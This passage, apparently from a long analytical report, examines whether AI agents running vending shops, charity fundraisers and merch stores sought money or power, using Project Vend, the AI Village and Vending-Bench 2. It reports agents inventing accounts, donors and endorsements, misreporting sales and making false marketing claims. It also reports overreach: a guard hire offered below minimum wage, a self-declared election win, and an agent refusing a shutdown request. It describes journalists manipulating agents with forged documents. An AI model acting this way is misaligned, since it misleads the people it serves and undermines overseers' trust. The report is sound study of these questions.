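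Ordinary hallucination, of the kind that produced Sarah, is enough to explain why Claudius gave out a wrong payment account, and putting the correct account in the prompt would probably have prevented the mistake. The helpfulness explanation can be stretched to cover it too, since practically all the deception that Andon Labs found consisted of agents making things up to please a customer. For example, an agent based on GPT-5 insisted that it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and when Backlund pressed it for details, it supplied a name for the tool and a list of inputs. Claudius may likewise have invented an account because someone asked where to pay. But a wrong account doesn't help a customer, and Claudius could have asked Andon Labs for the right one for free.

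## Project Vend, phase two: more profit, the same eagerness to please

The shop lost about a fifth of its money in its first month, but by December 2025 it was making a profit in most weeks. Anthropic and Andon Labs had switched to newer models, added tools, rewritten the instructions and given Claudius two AI colleagues. They had not trained a model specially for shopkeeping or added new defences against manipulation, and persistent customers could still talk Claudius into bad deals.

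One of the colleagues, a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash, had the job of focusing on money. It often wrote about profit and growth, so its record allows a comparison between what an agent says about money and what it does with it.

### New tools, new colleagues and three cities

Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4.5 later replaced Sonnet 4. The business, which Claudius had named "Vendings and Stuff", gained a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London. Anthropic expanded the shop to please employees in other offices who felt left out, so the growth is not evidence either way about the agent's ambitions.

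Claudius got a system for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, and its inventory now always showed what it had paid for each item. It could use a web browser to compare prices and delivery times, set itself reminders, and send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered anything. Backlund told Latent Space that a single agent had been jumping between about ten Slack threads at once. Andon Labs therefore had the new version run several branches in parallel, which shared some memory and still seemed like one shopkeeper to customers.

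A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts, hats and stress balls.

Claudius still had no payment interface, so purchases needed a person. In a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Backlund said its bank account was only an entry in Andon Labs' database. Backlund said Andon Labs was lenient about purchases but would stop something like a $6,000 titanium cube. The agents still had no way to move the shop's money anywhere else.

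### From weekly losses to weekly profits

Anthropic published a chart of all the machines' combined weekly profits. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October on. Petersson told Lichtenberg that after six months the machine was doing so well that it became "a bit boring". Andon Labs later moved on to a shop and a café.

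Clothius's stress ball was the most popular custom product and had a profit margin of over 40%. Some tungsten cubes also made money, especially after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on them itself. Hats with the shop's name on them sold at a 50% loss, and Anthropic isn't sure why.

Anthropic says that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was one of its most effective changes. In the first phase, the agent tended to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its new instructions made it look up both before replying. For example, if a lamp cost the shop $24 plus $6 for delivery, a guessed price of $25 would lose $5. An agent that looked up the costs first might quote $36 and make $6. Customers paid more and waited longer under the new system, but the quotes were realistic.

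Anthropic describes this as rediscovering the value of bureaucracy, since checklists act as a kind of institutional memory. They are especially useful to a language model that loses track of older events. If Claudius has to check the cost of tungsten every time, it doesn't need to remember that it once lost money on tungsten.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the procedures, because Anthropic kept changing the set-up and did not test the changes one by one. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, just before the steady profits began, so the better model may explain some of the improvement. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. None of these explanations requires the agent to have become keener on money. Checking costs before quoting a price, for example, would raise its earnings even if its attitude to profit stayed the same.

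### A chief executive that kept making exceptions

Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs created a second agent, Seymour Cash, because Claudius wasn't prioritizing the shop's finances. The company prompted Seymour "super hard" to be "super capitalistic" and always put profit first. Seymour could set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to Seymour on Slack.

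After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

A refund can cost a shop much more than a discount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop gives 100 discounts of $2 each and ten refunds of $15 each, at a total cost of $350. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, the shop gives 20 discounts and 30 refunds, which cost $490, or $140 more than before.

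Anthropic reported the changes but not the underlying amounts, so it is unknown whether this happened in the real shop. Some of the refunds may have been owed to customers whose orders never came, and a busier shop would give more refunds anyway. Still, Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money in spite of its CEO. An agent determined to keep cash would have been much stricter about refunds.

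Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. According to Backlund, their views converged as they went back and forth. Seymour would start out strict about margins, Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation, and Seymour would agree to an exception.

Petersson hypothesizes that both agents are still helpful assistants "deep down", whatever the prompt tells them to be. When they talk to each other for hours, their own messages fill the context window and crowd out information from outside. Nobody has tested this, but it fits the approval figures well. It also helps explain why a procedure worked better than an AI boss. A customer's sad story may sway a second copy of the model as it did the first, but it doesn't change a supplier's price.

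Clothius was a more successful addition, and Anthropic attributes this partly to its having a separate job. By mid-2026, with a newer Sonnet model, Seymour and Claudius had also divided up their work. Seymour ran new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests and was better at avoiding quotes that were too low.

### "Build the empire"

In a message that ended "Execute with discipline. Build the empire," Seymour congratulated Claudius on $408.75 of revenue and announced a quarterly target of $15,000. It also ruled that every financial decision needed its approval and that nothing could sell at a margin below 50%.

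Seymour's approval rule let it refuse nearly every concession, but it granted most of them. Someone who saw only this message might think that the agent strongly wanted growth and control. At the time, the business had brought in $2,649.20 towards its target, and Seymour miscalculated the remaining gap by $63.55.

The language is weak evidence partly because Andon Labs asked for it. An agent told to be extremely capitalistic will write like a caricature of a capitalist. The agents' language also drifted when nobody else was talking to them. Backlund and Petersson sometimes woke up to find that Seymour and Claudius had been messaging each other all night, in capital letters and emojis, about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Seymour celebrated going from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents" in under 13 hours, although the shop's machines were never on more than two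 continents.

Andon Labs grouped the agents' messages by similarity of meaning, and one group was religious and existential. Anthropic compares these messages to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" it had already described in its Claude 4 documentation. Claude models left to talk to each other can drift into this sort of language even when they have no business to run, so it probably had little to do with the shop's money.

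Andon Labs gives an even odder example in its August 2025 safety report. A CEO agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, very likely Seymour, wrote at length about an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT AUTHORITY APOCALYPSE" when it couldn't get customers the refunds they had asked for. Andon Labs handled refunds by hand, and its staff had not answered for a while.

Andon Labs treats this kind of escalation as a safety problem. In extreme cases, the agents believed matters were so urgent that they stopped using their tools efficiently, and an agent with more freedom might act on a dramatic misunderstanding. That risk is a good reason to monitor the agents' language, but it is separate from the concern about greed.

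A later quarrel comes closer to a struggle for control. In 2026, when the agents could buy from Amazon by operating a computer, Seymour and Claudius were deciding which of them should place an order. Seymour told Claudius to step away because it had "full control of this situation". Claudius had already started the checkout and hadn't read the message, and it cheerfully reported that it had just placed the order. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders and that they would have to talk about its job. Petersson half expected Seymour to fire Claudius. But both agents thought the shop needed the purchase, their dispute was about who should make it, and giving Claudius orders was Seymour's job.

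### Onions, a security guard and an election

Three episodes in the second phase look more like overreach, because the agents started to do things outside their role.

In the first, a product engineer asked Claudius to consider a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour called the idea brilliant and worked out the terms. The engineer would buy 400 pounds of onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the engineer $140 if onions rose to $1.00, and the engineer would pay the shop $60 if they fell to $0.50. Seymour added that the arrangement could work for other bulk goods.

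The contract would have moved the shop from selling snacks into small-scale commodities dealing, but a customer suggested it and the agents gained no control over anyone. The terms didn't favour the shop either, since it was taking on the risk of a price rise without charging for it. Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law banning such contracts. Seymour cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach".

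Claudius tried to hire a security guard on its own initiative after an employee reported seeing several people take items from the fridge without paying. It first proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and began negotiating the wage, offering $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

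The plan to hire a guard is the clearest case of overreach among the three, because Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and employing people would have given it more power. However, the guard was meant to protect the stock after a reported theft, and Claudius backed off when another employee objected. It remarked that the plan would have needed the CEO's approval anyway, but that requirement was a weak safeguard because Seymour, the CEO, rarely refused Claudius's other requests.

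The disputed election happened before Seymour started work. Andon Labs had asked Claudius to hold a vote on a name for the new CEO agent. One participant convinced Claudius that Tim Cook, the head of Apple, had pledged the votes of all 164,000 Apple employees to one suggestion, and Claudius counted them. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for that name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius eventually announced that Mihir was the actual CEO.

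The Decoder writes that Claudius stripped Seymour of control, but by Anthropic's account Seymour was only lined up for the CEO role at that point. Either way, Claudius gave a customer authority over the business and took no power for itself. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take control back, while Petersson remembers the human CEO resigning the next day. Neither describes any resistance from Claudius.

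### Seven office machines in August 2025

Andon Labs had already found similar weaknesses in other offices. Its August 2025 safety report covers seven machines at AI companies and similar firms, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 per machine. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help.

In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. A customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck, and the agent added one to an order that came to $14. When someone asked whether the promotion made financial sense, the agent estimated that the goods would cost about $493,345 and bring in $40. It sent Andon Labs an urgent request for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. The agent showed concern about bankruptcy only after a person had prompted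 it to do the sums, which supports Anthropic's view that compulsory checks help.

Another agent created its own board of directors, which nobody had asked for, and appointed a trusted customer as chairman. But a board normally supervises whoever runs the business, and an agent trying to gain control would be unlikely to start by appointing a customer to oversee it.

The agents running real machines also showed little sign of hoarding cash. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that they did not seem to have a notion of saving money for later. One agent with about $1,600 tried to buy five items at about $500 each. After an error message, it bought three, which left it with about $100. This was poor budgeting, and one would expect an agent that valued a large balance for its own sake to avoid spending so much of it.

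Andon Labs found that no agent sought more power than a growing business would, and its monitoring makes that finding more credible. Oversight models read the agents' messages in real time, and a reasoning model periodically reviewed longer stretches of the record. Each day, the agents received a scheduled prompt to reflect on their goals. They could also write private notes, which they were told nobody else could see, but Andon Labs read those too. The notes would be a natural place for an agent to mention a secret plan to accumulate money.

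The search still had gaps. The real-time oversight models saw only short stretches of text and often could not check whether an agent was telling the truth. Andon Labs could not see much of some models' reasoning and had to ask them for summaries. In 2026, Backlund said the company was probably still missing some things in the logs. The finding is good evidence against open or clumsy attempts to gain power, but weaker evidence against careful ones.

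### Three weeks at The Wall Street Journal

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees had mostly stopped trying to trick Claudius, so the company took the experiment to a newsroom. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a three-week trial that began in mid-November. The agent started with $1,000 and instructions to generate profits. The machine had no sensors or locks, so the trial relied on customers' honesty and an improvised security camera.

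The trial began with the old model, Sonnet 3.7. While only a few people could message it, it refused to sell cigarettes and wrote that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then the newspaper let nearly 70 journalists into the Slack channel. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded the agent over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It announced a two-hour "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" in which everything would be free. Another journalist, Rob Barry, then invented a company rule and told the agent to stop charging for goods, and it cut all its prices to zero.

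Around the same time, the agent bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000. The headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

In this version, Joanna Stern, who wrote the article, had to approve every purchase. She presumably approved the PlayStation. Human approval protects a shop's money only if the approver is trying to protect it, and the newsroom was trying to find out what the agent would do.

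In *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Tangermann attributes these purchases to two agents working together. The Wall Street Journal, however, reports that Seymour Cash was introduced only after the purchases, with the second version of the system. This version used Sonnet 4.5 and could place orders of up to $80 without approval, which gave it more control over money than Claudius had in Anthropic's own offices. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices and special items.

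Long returned with a forged document saying that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun and joy for the newspaper's employees. She also produced fake minutes of a board meeting that had suspended all for-profit sales and Seymour's power to approve things. Claudius told Seymour that this looked like fraud. Seymour told it to demand confirmation from one of four named people and said, "My CEO authority stands until proven otherwise." After more discussion, Seymour accepted the board's supposed decision and everything became free again.

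Seymour's first response was the closest either agent came to defending its own power in the newsroom. It was also correct, because the documents were fake and the owners would have wanted Seymour to stay in charge. An agent that cared a lot about keeping control would have had an excellent excuse to keep it, but Seymour gave it up without getting the confirmation it had asked for.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals as its context window filled up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, added that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones the public uses. Backlund had noticed a similar pattern in the earlier office trials, where Claude usually resisted tricks that took one or two messages but accepted stories that people built up over ten or more.

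When Andon Labs shut Claudius down, the agent said that its biggest dream was to prove that "a digital agent can build something meaningful with humans". That statement is no better evidence of Claudius's motives than Seymour's talk of an empire is of Seymour's.

Forged documents worked less well on a later Andon Labs agent called Vendo, which bought supplies for a Fortune conference in June 2026. About 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tried to make it fail. According to Lichtenberg, it rejected a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff, as well as requests for firearms and marijuana. But it lost track of several orders, recorded goods as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. This test differed from the newspaper's, so it does not prove that Andon Labs has solved the problem.

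One of the journalists also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, and it refused. Petersson wondered aloud whether AI systems might one day develop an instinct for self-preservation. But the journalist was a customer, and a shop agent that shuts down whenever a customer asks is as easy to exploit as one that obeys forged minutes. The refusal would have been much more worrying if Andon Labs had given the order.

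## The AI Village charity fundraisers of 2025 and 2026

AI Digest asked the agents in its AI Village to raise money for charity. They had nothing to sell, unlike the shop agents, whose takings stayed in the business. The first group raised $1,984 for two charities in the spring of 2025. A year later, a much more capable group raised only $510.

According to AI Digest, the first group's goal was to choose a charity together and raise "as much money as you can for it". Like "generate profits", this goal has no natural stopping point.

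### Two campaigns, a year apart

The Village began with a suggestion by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to give 100 agents a computer each and stream whatever they did. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, AI Digest tried it with four: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI. Each agent saw screenshots of its own computer and could move the mouse, click and type. The agents shared a group chat, which visitors to the website could join.

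The agents ran for about two hours a day for 30 days, between 2 April and 9 May 2025. As newer models came out, AI Digest swapped in GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed for the whole campaign.

After some research, the agents chose Helen Keller International, which gives children vitamin A supplements. Some supporters in the European Union could not donate to it across borders, so the agents opened a second page for Malaria Consortium. JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* records $1,481.00, and JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* records $502.26. AI Digest gives the second sum as $503. Several donors paid in pounds or euros, so exchange rates may explain the difference.

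In April 2026 the agents marked the Village's first anniversary by raising money for Doctors Without Borders (MSF). This time humans could not post in the chat. The donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, shows $505, while AI Digest counts $510 from 17 donors. The agents were also tracking a page on MSF's own donation platform, and the other $5 may have come from there.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
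| Agents in the Village | 4 at a time | about 12 |
| Group chat | open to visitors | agents only |
| Target | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average per donor | $76 | $30 |

The figure of 12 agents comes from *We hit $205 raised!*, a post by the AI Village agents themselves, and it overstates how many were raising money. For at least the later part of the campaign, several of the 12 were in a separate chat room playing a role-playing game.

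### About eight dollars per agent-hour

The 2025 campaign raised about $8.27 per agent-hour, based on four agents working two hours a day for 30 days, or 240 agent-hours. The 66 "agent hours" listed for the goal in AI Digest's timeline seem to be the hours the Village was running, regardless of how many agents were in it. Using that figure would give $30 per agent-hour, but AI Digest's profiles *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, *o1* and *GPT-4o* list 42, 30 and 18 hours, which is 90 hours for those three agents alone.

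The agents may have cost more to run than they raised. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo puts the cost of running the Village around the clock at $400,000 a year. If that figure is for four agents, it comes to about $11 per agent-hour.

Eight dollars an hour is a poor measure of the agents' skill, because most of the money came from people who were watching them. One person gave £100 to the Malaria Consortium, about half of what the page had received by 23 April, and left the message "Good work, agents!" A human fundraiser who wrote the same posts might well have raised less without the novelty of being an AI.

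The money also came in unevenly. According to o1's notes, the total was $400 when it left in the middle of April. By 23 April the two pages had about $1,704 between them, according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes, so roughly two thirds of the final sum arrived in about a week. Helen Keller International then received only $30 more in the last 16 days, although the agents were working the same hours and AI Digest had just brought in three newer models. If the agents' skill or effort had decided how much they raised, the money would probably have come in more steadily.

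The same problem makes it hard to compare the two years. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to people being less excited to follow along. Visitors could no longer chat with the agents, and by 2026 many people were using AI agents at work, so a fundraiser run by agents was less novel. The figures fit this explanation fairly well. The number of donors fell by about a third, but the average amount per donor fell by 60%, as one might expect if fewer people felt strongly about the project. With so few donors, though, a handful of generous people in 2025 could account for much of the difference.

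The 2026 agents also had less freedom to approach people. In December 2025 the Village agents had sent hundreds of unsolicited "appreciation" emails, including some to well-known programmers. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that two of them complained. By the second fundraiser, the agents needed approval to contact people unprompted, as gemini-3-1-pro explained in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*. AI Digest gave them a tool for requesting approval, but a bug lost all the requests on its first day. With less access to donors, the 2026 agents could easily have raised less money even though they were better models.

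### Documents, trackers and an invented address

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work in 2025. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, answered questions from the public, sent a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site whose readers are strongly interested in effective charities. The other agents achieved much less, mostly because they spent their time on other things.

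The agents spent a lot of that time on paperwork. According to Tekofsky, they wrote so many Google Docs, progress trackers and reports that AI Digest had to urge them to do something else. They also duplicated one another's tracking of the total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet created about 73 documents, according to its profile, which a Claude model wrote and which AI Digest warns may be inaccurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also repeatedly announced the same press release, even after noticing that it was repeating itself. o1 spent six days trying to send one email with an attachment.

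The agents also lost time trying to share files. In Tekofsky's view, Gemini 2.5 Pro's greatest achievement was sending the other agents a banner image through LimeWire, a file-sharing service, after the usual methods had kept failing. The agents had apparently believed for weeks that they all shared one computer, until they discovered on Day 35 that they each had their own.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to raise more money by thanking the donors by email, which was a good idea because people who are thanked tend to give again. It wrote the message without checking whether it had a way to reach them, then made up an address to send it to. When the email didn't work, the agent treated this as a technical fault and kept trying to fix it until a person told it that the address was not real.

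Visitors distracted the agents much as customers had distracted Claudius. They got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make a computer game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watch cat videos and Gemini 2.5 Pro to teach maths in Spanish, and one asked for a four-day itinerary for Warsaw. AI Digest had to start moderating the chat earlier than planned. But visitors were also the main source of donations, so entertaining them may have been a better way to raise money than spending the same time on another tracker.

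GPT-4o was idle for much of its time in the AI Village because it kept pausing itself, once for 12 hours at the start of the day's session. AI Digest never worked out why.

### 187,270 comments on one small site

The 2026 agents were much better at finishing things. They built a 29-page campaign site, made two YouTube videos and two games, and wrote guides to getting an employer to match a donation. But Tekofsky found that they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. They had spent the previous week talking to agents outside the Village, and they continued when the goal changed.

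The most extreme case was ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents. It had 37 writers, but Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments, or 99.9%. GPT-5.4 kept busy by repeatedly searching the Village's history to see what was going on, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox to avoid being given new work.

Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the agents were repeating themselves on these sites and listed some threads to avoid. When it later compressed its memory, it turned this sensible note into a dramatic warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

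Advertising to AI agents can bring in donations, because an agent may have an owner who can give money. One of Gemini's posts, *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*, asked any agents reading it to tell their humans to donate. At least one donation came from such a pair, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent and "his principal Evan", who had met the Village agents through their earlier contacts with outside AIs. Another donor was the person who had verified Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Two donors out of 17 is a respectable share, but too few to justify 187,270 comments.

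The 2026 agents still had some outside help, although Tekofsky describes them as fully autonomous now that the chat was closed to humans. A supporter called Minuteandone reached them anyway and acted as a tester for the whole campaign. GPT-5.4 had assumed that it couldn't open a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it that it could. Minuteandone also pointed out broken links and suggested that the agents make a game. The agents usually made the changes quickly.

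### Who held the donations

No agent held the donations in either year. The agents wrote the appeals and ran the pages, but the host sites, JustGiving in 2025 and Every.org in 2026, passed the money on to the charities. When the Village launched, Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* mentioned giving the agents access to money only as something to try in the future.

GPT-4o came closest to gaining direct control of some of the money. It spent days trying to set up Phantom, a cryptocurrency wallet, so that the campaign could accept crypto donations, but it never got past the screen for choosing a PIN. It then installed a different wallet, MetaMask, but there is no sign that it ever received a donation, and it gave up the project. A working wallet could have given GPT-4o direct control of donations, though its stated purpose was to collect for the charity. By the end of the campaign, the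 agents were directing crypto donors to The Giving Block, a service that handles such gifts for charities.

None of AI Digest's accounts describes an agent trying to divert, keep or take control of donations. This is some evidence against acquisitive behaviour even though no agent held the money, because an agent could have put another payment link in its posts or asked supporters to pay it directly.

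The agents also stopped asking for donations once the campaigns ended. In 2025 they checked the final total and drafted a report, although they lost nearly an hour to a problem with file permissions, according to AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal*. In 2026 GPT-5.4 went through dozens of pages changing "are raising money" to "raised money". An agent that cared about donations beyond its assigned goal would have had a reason to leave the appeals up.

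One agent did try to hold on to its position, though not during the fundraisers. In the Village's next project, an event for 100 people, o3 made itself the leader, and visitors asked for an election. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that o3 announced a result in its own favour without counting the votes. o3 gave up the role after Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked and found that nine of the 13 votes were against it. o3 later claimed to own another agent's survey account and put itself in charge of a tracking document.

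Tekofsky describes this as almost "baby's-first-power-seeking". o3 has an unusual habit of making up placeholder data and then treating it as real. This may explain some of the false claims, but it explains less well why so many of them put o3 in charge. The episode is stronger evidence of an agent seeking control than anything in the two fundraisers, even though the position came with no money and o3 gave it up when another agent produced the real count.

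When a visitor asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet if it would like an upgrade to a newer model, it replied that it was comfortable as it was and promised to do better. AI Digest replaced it on the 23rd day, and Tekofsky mentions no resistance.

### The box that the Claude models would not tick

JustGiving asked new users to tick a box marked "I am not a robot". Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get past it, although visitors told it that the decision was its own. Tekofsky says that the Claude models refused to tick such boxes, but the profile of Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes several attempts, each ending with the agent recognising that it could not complete the check. It is therefore unclear whether the agent thought ticking the box would be dishonest or thought it was unable to tick it.

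The refusal did little harm to the campaign, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened a page anyway. In a later contest, the Claude models got visitors to solve these tests by asking them to. Asking for help is more honest than posing as a human, but it still gets the agent into the website. OpenAI's o3 tried to solve one of the tests itself but got stuck looking for a toy airplane.

The 2025 agents also passed up some publicity. According to GPT-4o's notes, the team considered promoting the fundraiser on the Soyjak website but found it unsuitable for a professional campaign. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned down requests to write controversial tweets. Either might have brought in a few more donors, so these decisions suggest that there were limits to what the agents would do for money.

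### Were the agents honest about the totals?

The totals the agents published were mostly accurate. Their final appeal of 2025, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, matches JustGiving's records to within a dollar. In 2026 they gave readers links to the donation platforms' live data. The agents kept their private records less carefully. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noted a combined total of $1,678, although its own figures for the two pages added up to $1,704.17.

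The biggest mistake was about the previous year's total. Gemini 3.1 Pro announced that the 2026 campaign had raised $235 and beaten the 2025 total of $232, but the 2025 campaign had raised more than eight times that amount. The $232 came from a page belonging to one of the agents, and none of them had checked it against JustGiving. Binksmith corrected them on Day 378. Gemini then published the real figure in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, which showed that the campaign still had to raise most of the money needed to beat the record. An agent trying to exaggerate its success would have had no reason to publish the correction.

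o1 did exaggerate. When Binksmith asked it about the campaign's "major donors", it described three philanthropists and a family foundation, none of which existed. After people in the chat became sceptical, it said that it was not free to confirm any identities.

The fundraisers also contained smaller inaccuracies. The Malaria Consortium page promised that 100% of each donation would go directly to the charity's work, but JustGiving's own text on the same page says charities pay a small fee. In 2026 the agents put a thank-you letter generator on their site, and Minuteandone complained that it felt like lying because the letters did not come from the agents and were not personal. The agents then changed the generator.

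The Village agents were far less truthful when nobody could easily check what they said. In two projects in late 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and most contained false statements, including invented endorsements and user numbers. Tekofsky found no message in which an agent said it intended to lie. The fundraising totals were probably more accurate because donors could check them on a public page.

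### A contest for profit

Between the two fundraisers, AI Digest also ran a contest in which the agents had to make money for themselves, or at least for their own shops. From 26 June to 16 July 2025, four agents each ran an online merchandise store, and the one with the most profit would win. They used Printful, a company that prints and ships products to order, so they did not need to buy any stock. They had no money for advertising. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) gives the official results:

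| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |

Together they made $255, or about $2 per agent-hour. Opus won by selling more, although it kept only 22% of its revenue as profit, compared with 34% for Sonnet. At Sonnet's margin, Opus would have earned about $194 on the same revenue.

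The agents were not very good at keeping track of what they earned. o3 thought it had no orders when it had eight. Gemini blamed software bugs for a series of problems, most of which were its own misclicks, and wrote a public plea for help as "a trapped AI". It was surprised to hear that it had sold anything. Opus misread its dashboard and thought it had sold far more than it had.

Visitors again misled the agents, flooding the chat in the first days with invented market news, such as a surge in goldfish merchandise and a government subsidy for Japanese bears. Gemini 2.5 Pro recalls in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that it instantly replaced its planned design with a bear, trying to follow the supposed demand. AI Digest then closed the chat to humans to see how the agents would do without their advice.

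Opus's marketing came closer to dishonesty for profit than anything else in the Village. It published more than 25 articles on Telegraph, a site that lets anyone post instantly, with headlines about sudden rushes of orders. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* reports that it also advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5%. o3 went through the checkout, found no discount and published an article saying so. Opus had badly misread its dashboard, so it may have believed in the rush of orders. It had less excuse for not withdrawing the discount claim after o3's article, which it treated as part of the mystery.

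The agents otherwise competed gently, and kept telling one another how to fix technical problems although they knew that only one of them could win. A visitor suggested that Opus write as a "dark overlord" with a rising empire, and it did so for days until Binksmith asked it to stop, but somebody had given it this role, as with Seymour Cash's capitalism. o3's behaviour on the last day looks more like an attempt to game the contest. It tried to place an order with its own shop before the deadline, but couldn't load the payment details in time.

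When the contest ended, Binksmith told the agents that they could do as they pleased with the stores and gave them a few days off. Their situation resembled that of an agent whose shop has closed, leaving it with money and no further task. The agents spent much of the time dealing with customers' complaints that most of the T-shirts came in only one size. Opus cut a price from $32 or more to $20 on a visitor's advice. Gemini wrote that it might donate its $22 to an open-source browser project. One of the agents, probably Gemini, looked for somewhere to donate but gave up in frustration at the websites.

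Nobody seems to have tested whether Gemini could have spent the $22, and its remark was partly a joke about its browser troubles. Even so, Gemini had no assigned use for the money, and its first suggestion was to give it away.

### What the organisers think the Village can show

Tekofsky rejects the idea that the AI of 2025 was better at fundraising than the AI of 2026 ("Obviously not!"). In Tekofsky's view, the Village is a field experiment, closer to an anthropologist's stay in a real village than to a laboratory test. It can show how agents behave when they interact with one another, the internet and the public over a long time, but it cannot isolate why two runs differ, because the world changes between them. For example, AI Digest could put the 2025 models back in the Village with an open chat, but it could not recreate the public's curiosity about the first fundraiser run by AI agents.

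Kokotajlo calls the Village "kinda an anti-benchmark", since nobody breaks the task into neat steps for the agents. This makes it good for finding behaviour that a benchmark's designers would not have thought to test, such as an agent leaving 187,270 comments on a blog or o3 inventing the result of an election. A single clear case shows that an agent sometimes does such a thing, but not how often or why.

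The first fundraiser alone produced 60 hours of footage on each of five channels, and AI Digest had software summarise it before people looked for patterns. A quiet attempt to get hold of money could be missing from the summaries. The summaries can also repeat the agents' false beliefs. A Claude model wrote the summary of the merchandise contest, crediting Opus with 40 orders and o3 with none, and reporting that Gemini never managed to list a product. Binksmith checked the Printful accounts and found 24 orders for Opus, eight for o3 and four for Gemini.

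## Vending-Bench 2: how much of the available profit agents take

The AI Village's merchandise shops made very little money, but later agents have earned far more in simulation. Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, a harder version of its simulated vending business, in November 2025. By September 2026, the leading agent was finishing the simulated year with more than $15,000. Andon Labs thinks a good strategy would make about four times as much.

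### A harder year and a plainer goal

Andon Labs kept the starting money, the daily fee and Backlund and Petersson's sales formula from the first version. But the agent now has a full simulated year, and the run ends early only if the agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Slides from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), give the length of a run as about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks listed.

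Suppliers are much harder to deal with than before. Some quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, and even the honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries can be late or fail, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand expensive refunds at any time. Andon Labs based these changes on its experience with real vending machines. It also gave the agent better tools for notes and reminders.

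According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, the agent also pays $100 per million tokens it writes, and the program trims the agent's context at 69,000 tokens. A 500-word email of about 700 tokens therefore costs seven cents. If the email gets ten cents a can off an order of 100 cans, it saves $10, so the charge is no reason to skip bargaining. The charge would matter much more if agents really wrote the 60 to 100 million tokens per run that Andon Labs reports, since that would cost $6,000 to $10,000, but the count probably includes text that the agents only read.

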